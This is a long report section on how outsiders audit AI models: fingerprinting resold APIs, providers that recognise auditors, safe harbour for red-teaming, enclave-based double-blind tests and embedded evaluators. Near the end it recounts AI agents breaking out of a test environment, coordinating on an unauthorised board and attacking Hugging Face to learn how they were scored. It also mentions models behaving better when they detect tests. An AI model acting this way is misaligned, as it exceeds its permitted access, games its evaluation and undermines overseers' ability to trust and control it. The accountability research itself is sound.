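The method also needs answers known to come from the genuine model for comparison. No outsider has a copy of a closed model such as Claude, so an auditor can only compare the developer's API with that API's earlier answers, or a reseller's API with the developer's. If the developer had from the first day served a weaker model than it advertised, neither comparison would reveal it.

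A safety study that buys model access from an unofficial reseller may measure the wrong model. Many researchers use these resellers, or "shadow APIs", because OpenAI's official API is not available in China, Russia or Iran, and official prices are high for students. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 of these services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services with fingerprinting, which identifies a model from its characteristic answers to chosen questions, and 11 of the 24 failed. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint is evidence but not proof of which model answered, and that it doesn't establish that the seller meant to deceive.

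Later tests extract more information from each answer. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) ranks each API answer among a set of answers from a genuine copy of the model. If the API serves the same model, every rank should be equally likely. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint. It needs only the developer's official API as a reference, so it also works for resold closed models. It detected all 155 substitutions tested and raised no false alarms on 16 genuine endpoints.

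A seller can make detection harder by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. If it does so for 10% of them, an auditor who sends 200 requests gets about 20 answers from the cheaper model and 180 from the advertised one. Answers also differ among honest sellers, because they use different randomness settings or add their own standing instructions. An auditor who treats every deviation as fraud will accuse honest companies, but may miss real fraud by allowing for all these differences.

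TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) tackles this by looking at individual answers. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it:

*z* = (observed surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

Different settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the auditor first adjusts for the overall shift and then counts the answers with a *z* above 3. The API fails if the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce. In trials with 200 requests and 10% substitution, the method had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings. It wrongly flagged honest sellers in at most 6.9% of audits. Adapted versions of the 2024 and 2025 tests detected nothing in the company's main comparison, where the company calibrated them to tolerate the same honest differences. But API-TAIL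 had no power in one case, even with 400 requests. The substitute in that case was an older release of the same model, which a seller could plausibly use.

### When the provider recognises the auditor

A seller that recognises the auditor can pass any of these tests by giving the auditor the genuine model and everyone else a cheaper one. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) recounts how the cars' software detected laboratory emissions tests and changed the engine's settings to pass them. The cars emitted far more on the road. American regulators call such software a defeat device.

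Laboratory tests did not reveal that Volkswagen's diesel cars were programmed to lower their emissions when tested. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the cars' emissions on the road, in a study commissioned by a non-profit, the International Council on Clean Transportation, and the US Environmental Protection Agency issued a notice of violation in 2015. *Algorithmic audits of algorithms, and the law* (2022) warned that a company could likewise show auditors an acceptable version of its system, so finding no bias doesn't prove there is none.

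Auditors can check whether an API treats their tests differently by testing from an account that looks like any other customer's. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* forbids companies to identify the firm's traffic by account, internet address, content or pattern of requests and then serve it differently. The firm sends identical requests from its main account and from independent ones, and investigates if the results differ materially. A company that cheats can lose its place in the rankings, and the firm may say publicly what happened. According to Hill-Smith, no developer has objected to the anonymous accounts, since each wants to be sure that its competitors can't cheat either.

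An anonymous account hides the auditor's identity, but the questions may still reveal the audit. A seller could recognise a well-known benchmark from its wording and send those requests to a better model. Private questions and new prompts make this harder. The AI model may also detect that it is being tested, as the previous section described, and an anonymous account will not prevent that.

Ferrara extends the term "defeat device" to a case from April 2025. Meta submitted a model called "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes, where it briefly came second. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons and changed its rules. The parallel with Volkswagen is loose, because Meta supplied the special version itself, under a name that included "Experimental", and didn't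 need to detect a test. But the public was misled in a similar way, because the ranking was for a model that people could not get.

A company can also switch models after an audit. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) analyses a platform that shows the auditor a fair model and then replaces it with a more accurate but possibly unfair one. Auditors can defend against this by repeating tests at unpredictable times, but these tests cannot expose everything. According to *Adversarial Multiplicity* (2026), an auditor with the training data and code would detect that a developer had edited a model's weights by hand to get the desired results, but an auditor who can only send queries would not.

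### What an ordinary account cannot do

Rate limits, which cap how often an account can make requests, mainly hinder large tests. An account limited to 500 requests a minute would need 100 hours to send the 3 million queries required to put the upper bound on a failure rate at one in a million.

The cost depends on what the auditor wants to know. An identity check with API-TAIL costs less than 16 cents in API charges, and the founders of Artificial Analysis spent only hundreds of dollars on all their benchmarking when they began. Long tasks on the newest models cost more. In September 2026, the average task in the firm's main index cost $3.26 on GPT-6 Astra and $7.63 on Claude Fable 5.1. Results vary from run to run, so the firm repeats many of its tests, which multiplies the cost.

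Auditors may be unable to repeat their results if the seller changes or withdraws the model. Gao and colleagues collected answers from Anyscale, one of the nine companies, shortly before it withdrew the service in August 2024, so nobody can now repeat that part of the audit. Keeping the raw answers helps, and the researchers published a million from their project, but other people can only re-analyse these, not ask new questions.

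Filters also hide what the model can do, and a tester with an ordinary account cannot have them switched off. They can block questions even in a plain test of knowledge. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* notes that some questions may lower a model's score because every available API blocks them, although the firm considers the effect immaterial. The effect matters much more in tests of dangerous abilities.

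Consumer products may also differ from the API. A chatbot app can add its own standing instructions, tools and filters. If Keel, the invented auditor, gets weapons instructions through Marlow's API, Marlow may fairly reply that its app would have blocked them. The app could also give instructions that the API would not, for example if only the app lets the model search the web. Keel would have to test both before saying anything about Marlow's promise to its chatbot's users.

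### Terms of use and the safe harbour proposal

A researcher with enough money and time may still violate the developer's terms of service by running the test. In early 2024, Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers prohibited many standard safety tests, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards). The terms let developers close accounts or take legal action. Longpre and colleagues knew of accounts suspended during public interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether its image generator copied existing works. Suspensions without refunds can cost a researcher hundreds of dollars, and bans on credit cards and email addresses make it hard to open a new account.

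No one knows how many people these rules deterred. Longpre et al. drew partly on informal conversations with colleagues who had chosen to do safety research, and they acknowledge that this leaves out anyone who was too worried to start.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposed that developers make two voluntary commitments. The first, a legal safe harbour, is a promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow the developer's disclosure policy. In the United States, this would cover claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and under the part of copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or collecting their data, and usually keep the details confidential for about 90 days. The developer could not be the sole judge of good faith. A developer can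 waive only its own claims, so researchers could still face criminal charges, for example for generating illegal images.

A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue does little for researchers whose accounts have been suspended. A university or another trusted body could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of their access. Alternatively, the developer could offer a transparent appeal process and restore accounts it closed unfairly.

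One objection is that criminals would also say they were doing research. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection depends on what people do, so someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to commit fraud would have broken the conditions and could still be sued. This is a good answer for the legal safe harbour, because a court can examine the conduct afterwards. It is less convincing for protecting accounts from suspension, because if a developer leaves an account open while somebody extracts instructions for a weapon, a later finding of bad faith comes too late. The objection is also stronger than it was in 2024, because models have become much better at cyberattacks. Approving researchers in advance reduces the danger, but it brings back some of the gatekeeping that public APIs avoid. Longpre and colleagues concede that developers might choose only a few partners or exclude their critics.

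Developers have adopted parts of the proposal. After reading an early draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic had safe harbours for conventional security research, but they alone decided who was acting in good faith. Developers have since also offered rewards for jailbreaks. Anthropic began an invitation-only programme in 2024, and OpenAI's 2025 reward for jailbreaks on biological questions required an application and a non-disclosure agreement. Such programmes authorise and pay the chosen testers, but the developer still decides who may test and what they may publish.

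### Reporting flaws and a legal right of access

At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind said that AI lacks the settled rules that ordinary software security has about whom to tell about a flaw and when. A flaw in a model can affect every company that builds on its API, so telling only the developer may not be enough. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council added that legal protection for security testing does not clearly extend to research on bias or harmful answers.

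In 2025, Longpre and a larger group of colleagues proposed a remedy in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They called for a standard form for flaw reports, so that developers can reproduce each problem and judge how urgent it is. Developers would run disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs and protect the people who report flaws. A shared system would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. If a jailbreak found on Marlow's chatbot also worked on its competitors' models, the finder would not have to contact and negotiate with each company separately.

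All of these arrangements still depend on developers' goodwill. Social media researchers faced similar problems, including suspended accounts and letters from company lawyers, but they now have a legal right to request data in the European Union. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets vetted researchers request data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks to society. A national regulator decides whether the researchers qualify. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and publish their results free of charge. A platform can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, but it can't refuse the request outright. Researchers can also study data that is already public on a platform without the full vetting, and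 in December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included obstructing this access. The Act sets a precedent for taking the choice of researchers away from the company under study, but it gives them no right to attack a model or to keep an account open while doing so. The EU's code of practice, covered in a later section, contains legal protection for testers of AI models.

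## Testing a model while both sides keep their secrets

Anyone who tests a closed model through its developer's API hands the developer the test questions. The questions could end up in the next model's training data, by design or by accident, and a good score on the same test would then mean little. The auditor could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but the developer would have to hand over the weights. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that they know of no outside evaluator that has received a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

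Leaks of test questions appear to be common. Trask and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of them in roughly half of 31 models. A developer can promise in a contract not to log an auditor's questions, but the auditor has to trust that nobody logs them by mistake. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argued that the methods then available did too little to protect both sides' secrets, especially the evaluators'.

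### The August 2026 pilot

On 27 August 2026, Google announced that outsiders had tested its model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without either side revealing its secrets. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." Google supplied the model and the cloud computers. OpenMined, a non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the test. AVERI, the auditing institute that worked with Apollo on white-box access, ran the test with questions from MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own private questions about harmful content in Singapore's context.

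AVERI took its prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, it has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. The pilot used reserve prompts that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm.

The participants published the method but no safety score. MINT Research, summarising AVERI's own account, reports that AVERI graded the answers and gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale figures. AVERI took no payment for the work. It refuses cash from frontier developers but accepts API credits from several of them, including Google DeepMind.

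Flash-Lite was the fastest and cheapest model in a family already more than a year old, although Google describes it as "frontier class". A leak of its weights would presumably have hurt Google much less than a leak of its best model. The pilot is therefore only weak evidence that developers would trust the method with their most valuable weights.

It still went further than OpenMined's 2024 rehearsal with Anthropic and the UK institute. The rehearsal used GPT-2, an old model with public weights, and five rows of a public biology dataset. Loading and running everything took 71 seconds. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the rehearsal fell short of the main goal, because neither side had put a real secret at risk.

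### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is an isolated part of a processor. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The computer's owner can't read the contents, even by removing the memory and examining it. Large AI models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), so the pilot used an NVIDIA GPU with this kind of protection alongside an Intel processor.

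An auditor needs to know what the software inside the enclave will do with its questions, and encryption alone doesn't reveal this. Remote attestation addresses the problem with a signed proof of which code is running. It relies on cryptographic hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from files. The same file always gives the same hash, the slightest change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file to match. The chip hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the list of hashes with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip. The manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone check that the signature came from a genuine chip.

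Keel, the invented auditor, could use an enclave to test Marlow's chatbot as follows:

1. Keel or Marlow rents a computer and starts the enclave. Whoever does so can switch it off, but gets no other special powers.
2. Each side sends the enclave a new random number and receives a signed attestation that includes it, so nobody can pass off an old attestation as new. The attestation also contains an encryption key, and only this enclave can decrypt what the two sides encrypt with it.
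3. Each side compares the hashes in the attestation with the ones it expects. If the source code is public and always builds into an identical file, Keel can build the software itself and calculate the correct hash.
4. Marlow encrypts and uploads the weights and the code that runs the model. Keel does the same with its questions and test code.
5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves the run.
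6. The enclave runs the test, sends the agreed output to the agreed recipients and shuts down.

The output could be a single score. In the pilot, AVERI received the model's answers, which its staff decrypted and graded.

The fifth step is difficult because the code may be secret, and code that Keel approves without being able to read it might copy Keel's questions out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues point out that even a secret model consists largely of ordinary operations from public software libraries, such as adding two lists of numbers. Marlow can black out the parts that would reveal its design, and OpenMined's software checks that the hidden parts call only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out. Keel then knows that the hidden code cannot leak its questions, although it still doesn't know exactly what that code calculates.

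### What AVERI still had to trust

The pilot did not fully follow this design. Gemini relies on some of Google's own functions, and replacing them all with public ones would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI accepted that it could not check all the code. The enclave's operating system has public source code, but outsiders can't build an identical copy because the build requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation.

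Cloud customers normally use enclaves to protect themselves from a dishonest cloud company, which would need the chip manufacturer's help to cheat. In the pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the auditee, and it also vouched for the attestation. AVERI's confidence that Google could not see the questions therefore depended partly on Google's honesty. The arrangement was still much better than an ordinary API at preventing accidental leaks, because the questions never entered Google's normal logs.

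Both sides also have to trust the chip. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) cites several published attacks on enclaves, including one that gives the processor false information about its memory layout. Attestation offers some protection, because an auditor can refuse to use a chip whose built-in software lacks the latest security fixes.

### Linking the tested model to the model on sale

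Marlow could load a safer model into the enclave than the one it sells, and the procedure would still run without error. Trask and colleagues describe no check that the weights in the pilot matched those that Google's customers use.

Schnabl and colleagues, a team at Cambridge, designed a way to make this check with hashes. During the audit, the enclave calculates the hash of the model, *H*(*M*), and the hash of the test code and questions, *H*(*T*). It then signs both together with the result, *R*:

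attestation = Sign(*H*(*M*), *H*(*T*), *R*)

The attestation goes into a public log. It doesn't reveal the weights or the questions, but if either side later substitutes a different file, the hash will change. When a customer uses the chatbot, another enclave loads the model on sale, calculates its hash and stops if the hash doesn't match the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the audited model. If the answer is harmful, the customer can show a regulator that the audit missed something.

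This gives much stronger evidence than the statistical tests of APIs in the previous section, but Marlow would have to serve its customers from enclaves. The hash covers only the files that go into it, so if Marlow left out the system prompt or the filters, it could change them after the audit without anyone noticing. Even a harmless update to the weights would produce a new hash, so Marlow would need a new audit or some other evidence that the old result still applied.

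Schnabl and colleagues allow one change to the model being audited. If the full model is too large for the audit enclave, another enclave can make a quantised copy, with less precise weights, and attest that it came from the original. The audit is then run on the copy instead of the full model, but the two may behave differently. In the researchers' prototype, a quantised Llama model answered 51.4% of a set of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the unquantised version, although the set-ups also differed in other ways.

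### What it costs

The Cambridge team measured the cost of its prototype on Amazon's cloud in 2025. The enclave could not use a GPU, so the team ran the quantised model, which has 8 billion weights, on ordinary processors. Speed is measured in tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time.

| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave on an ordinary processor | 1.84 | $5.80 |
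| Ordinary processor without an enclave | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| GPU without an enclave (unquantised model) | 202 | $0.12 |

Running the model in the enclave was only about 10% slower than running it on an ordinary processor without one, but it cost roughly twice as much because the enclave needed a larger machine. Compared with the GPU, the enclave cost about 48 times as much, mostly because it had to do without a GPU. Schnabl and colleagues emphasise a figure of 21.7 times, but that matches the ordinary processor without an enclave. At these speeds, 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take nearly 13 days and cost $116 in the enclave, compared with under three hours and $2.40 on the GPU.

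Enclaves that include a GPU should run with far less overhead. Trask and colleagues put it at less than 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's tests in 2023, not the Gemini pilot. Schnabl and colleagues expected a production version to have an overhead of about five times. Model size is another obstacle. The pilot's GPU had 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs with encrypted connections between them. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next goal.

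For now, they say, the main bottleneck is that people have to negotiate legal agreements and review code. Standard contracts and software might remove this bottleneck, but better chips will not.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and reading rooms

With a zero-knowledge proof, Keel would not have to trust a chip manufacturer. Marlow would publish the hash of its weights, run the model on its own computers, and produce a mathematical proof that the weights with that hash gave these answers. Keel could check the proof without learning anything else about the weights. But Marlow needs to see the questions to run them, so this kind of proof protects only the developer's secret. It is also very slow. Schnabl and colleagues describe a 2024 system of this kind by South and colleagues as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach.

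The two sides could also use a secure reading room. Keel's staff would visit Marlow, test the model on a computer with no outside connection, and take away only the notes that Marlow had cleared. The model would run at full speed without any new cryptography, and Keel could read documents and question engineers during the same visit. The main costs would be travel and supervision, which would add up if many auditors came.

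A reading room depends more on trust. If the computer belongs to Marlow, Marlow could record the questions. If Keel brings its own, Marlow has to put its weights on a machine it doesn't control. Keel's staff will also remember some of what they see. The usual remedy is a non-disclosure agreement, which lets Marlow sue after a leak, whereas an enclave is meant to prevent one. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) treats such agreements as one part of a toolkit for keeping outside evaluations confidential.

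### What stays in dispute

Enclaves weaken one of the developers' main arguments against deeper access, which is that outsiders might steal the weights. In principle, Keel could send in code that examines the model's activations and releases only a summary. The pilot did not try this; AVERI had only black-box access, asking questions and reading answers, which is below the higher access levels that Charnock and colleagues proposed.

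Marlow would also have to approve every test. It could reject the code that examines activations, refuse to load a version of the model without safety training, or allow only one afternoon for all the testing. An enclave can enforce whatever terms the two sides agree on, but it doesn't give Keel more power to negotiate them.

Hiding the questions also has drawbacks. If Keel reports that the chatbot gave weapons instructions 12 times, Marlow can't reproduce the failures or dispute the grading unless Keel reveals some of its questions. Marlow also can't watch for misuse, because the encryption would hide a dishonest tester's requests too. Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind tests to be particularly important for sensitive evaluations, such as those on cybersecurity, where the danger of misuse is also greatest.

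Keeping the test questions secret does not guarantee an accurate score. A developer can train its model on AILuminate's 12,000 public practice prompts, and if the private ones are similar, the score may rise without any leak. The improvement might be real or limited to questions written in that style.

An enclave does little to help Keel check Marlow's promise that a committee approves each release. Keel could run a program over encrypted minutes to look for missing signatures, but it could not tell whether Marlow had left out a meeting or written the minutes afterwards.

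## Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a long task on its own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI then let three outside researchers into its offices to examine what the agents had done. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had both agreed to longer stays by "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company and can see some of its records and question some of its staff.

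### The review of the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI commissioned the outside review itself, approaching METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms in unusual detail. On 29 July, the three reviewers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.

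Under the agreement, the reviewers did not examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, how well the company had investigated, whether its planned fixes would work, or how training had produced the behaviour. They also had no criteria to judge OpenAI against, so their review was a factual investigation rather than an audit.

OpenAI planned for two days on site but invited the reviewers back twice, for six days in all, and the extra visits improved the evidence considerably. At first the reviewers had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from agents that had used an unauthorised message board, some of which were also in the first set. The reviewers also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

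To check that the transcripts were reasonably complete, the reviewers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the messages, although many transcripts had gaps. Financial auditors do something similar when they trace a sample of deliveries to the invoices. However, OpenAI supplied both sets of records, which weakens the check.

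The reviewers spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted this model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it kept the reviewers from running experiments on the most important model.

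They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most sought information about how their test was scored. The agents often acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

Nobody could have read all the transcripts in six days, so the reviewers used an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for much of the analysis. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The model made mistakes that the reviewers did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The reviewers saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Embedded evaluators will probably face this problem again, because a company's records can easily contain more than a small team can read.

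OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the reviewers' private report to OpenAI, so the reviewers paraphrased others. In return, the reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work and say whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They stated that it had not, except where the report noted it. They also revised the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on a draft.

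Wijk and colleagues say in a footnote that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which sentences would have been more critical if OpenAI had been legally required to give the evaluators access.

Critics focused on the limits OpenAI had set. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who compared the review to a plane crash investigation whose scope the manufacturer had limited. The comparison is fair with respect to investigators' powers, since air accident investigators do not need the manufacturer's permission. The reviewers, however, thought OpenAI had been very forthcoming and had set an excellent precedent.

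On 9 September, US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the restrictions (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). He asked whether OpenAI had refused the reviewers any information, why it had provided data for only a limited period, and whether the reviewers had unrestricted access to the relevant logs for the whole operation. He also asked what part the board's Safety and Security Committee had played in the investigation and the work with the reviewers. Other researchers had meanwhile found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and Blumenthal asked whether the reviewers had received data about those posts.

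His letter cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI allowed data from only one week. The review says the agreed period was longer, from 26 June to 13 July, but virtually all the transcripts date from 7 July or later, so the letter is close to right about what the reviewers read.

### The September promises

The incident strengthened the case for putting evaluators inside companies. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model as an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. An outside tester who saw only final products before launch would never have come across it.

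Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) generalises the argument. Some of the worst failures could happen while a model is in use inside the company, long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it, so evaluators need to see how it acts in ordinary work. Apollo hopes to be an embedded evaluator itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the Hugging Face incident supports at least the first two points.

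In early September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Anthropic promised METR wide-ranging access. On 12 September, Altman said that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

The evaluators replied with conditions. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition whose members include METR and AVERI, published a letter signed by dozens of people, among them the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) lists the main demands:

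- An evaluator should have the same access to systems, data, tools and workspaces as the company's own assessors.
- It should be able to go directly to the board and other governing bodies.
- It should be free to publish its results.
- The company should not retaliate against it.
- Each company should admit several evaluators with different specialities and points of view.

These conditions support one another. Freedom to publish is of little use to an evaluator who has seen only what the company chose to show, and an evaluator who expects to lose access after a critical report may not use that freedom. Having several evaluators would make it harder for the company to quietly replace a critic, and one team might notice what another had come to take for granted.

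On the same day, Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture's staff will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic acknowledged that there were not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, nor a settled way to fund them. Accenture also helps businesses adopt AI, which gives it useful knowledge of how customers use the models and a commercial interest in the models' success.

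### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a six-person METR team had begun to receive employee-like access, with company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic was also working with Accenture and with SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks, and had begun talks with Hugging Face.

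*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. But the company can require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

On 12 August, METR began gathering evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can check its safety. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal training data on their progress, and researchers who could explain the figures. Anthropic could decline individual requests, but METR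 still got more access than it expected. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a rate of 1.3 or three times the earlier pace would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was an index combining many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI by October 2026, and called this estimate subjective.

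METR also learnt how misleading staff impressions could be. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But research also involves waiting for training runs and trying ideas that fail, so the company's progress may have sped up much less.

The most useful finding for outsiders may be that Anthropic was less certain in the private version of its report than in the public one, a difference that no test through an API could have revealed. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public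 statement was not false, but METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models the company had on 15 July was low. But it disagreed about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR found plausible.

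Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could describe where the gaps were and which conclusions depended on them, but it said readers were left relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as commercially necessary. Secrets about how to speed up AI research are probably among a developer's most valuable. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic removed more than it had to.

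### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations: the evaluators METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model as it computes). The table draws on the terms the evaluators published and on Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes OpenAI's plans.

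| Evaluator | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; no published results on internal-only models |
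| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful outcomes | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, is planned |
| Goodfire | Training runs, by analysing the model's internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |

The pilots give evaluators far more access than a few days with a private API. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers training, testing and internal use. In the first stage, Apollo is to receive earlier versions of models, training records, flagged incidents and access to selected researchers. This information and access could help Apollo find out whether training had rewarded the behaviour that a later test is meant to catch. By contrast, Goodfire looks more like a contractor who improves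 OpenAI's methods than an assessor who reports to the public, as Mowshowitz remarks.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that none of this is employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could deter employees who have something awkward to report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

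Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This rule is defensible because a casual remark may be wrong or out of date, but it gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence that embedded staff are best placed to collect. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

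Under its agreement with Transluce, OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on each request for further access. Transluce can take an objection to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee will also receive the unredacted report. This partly meets the Forum's request for a line to the board. However, the public version cannot include anything about internal-only models, and one such model drove the Hugging Face attack.

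### Minimum conditions and levels of assurance

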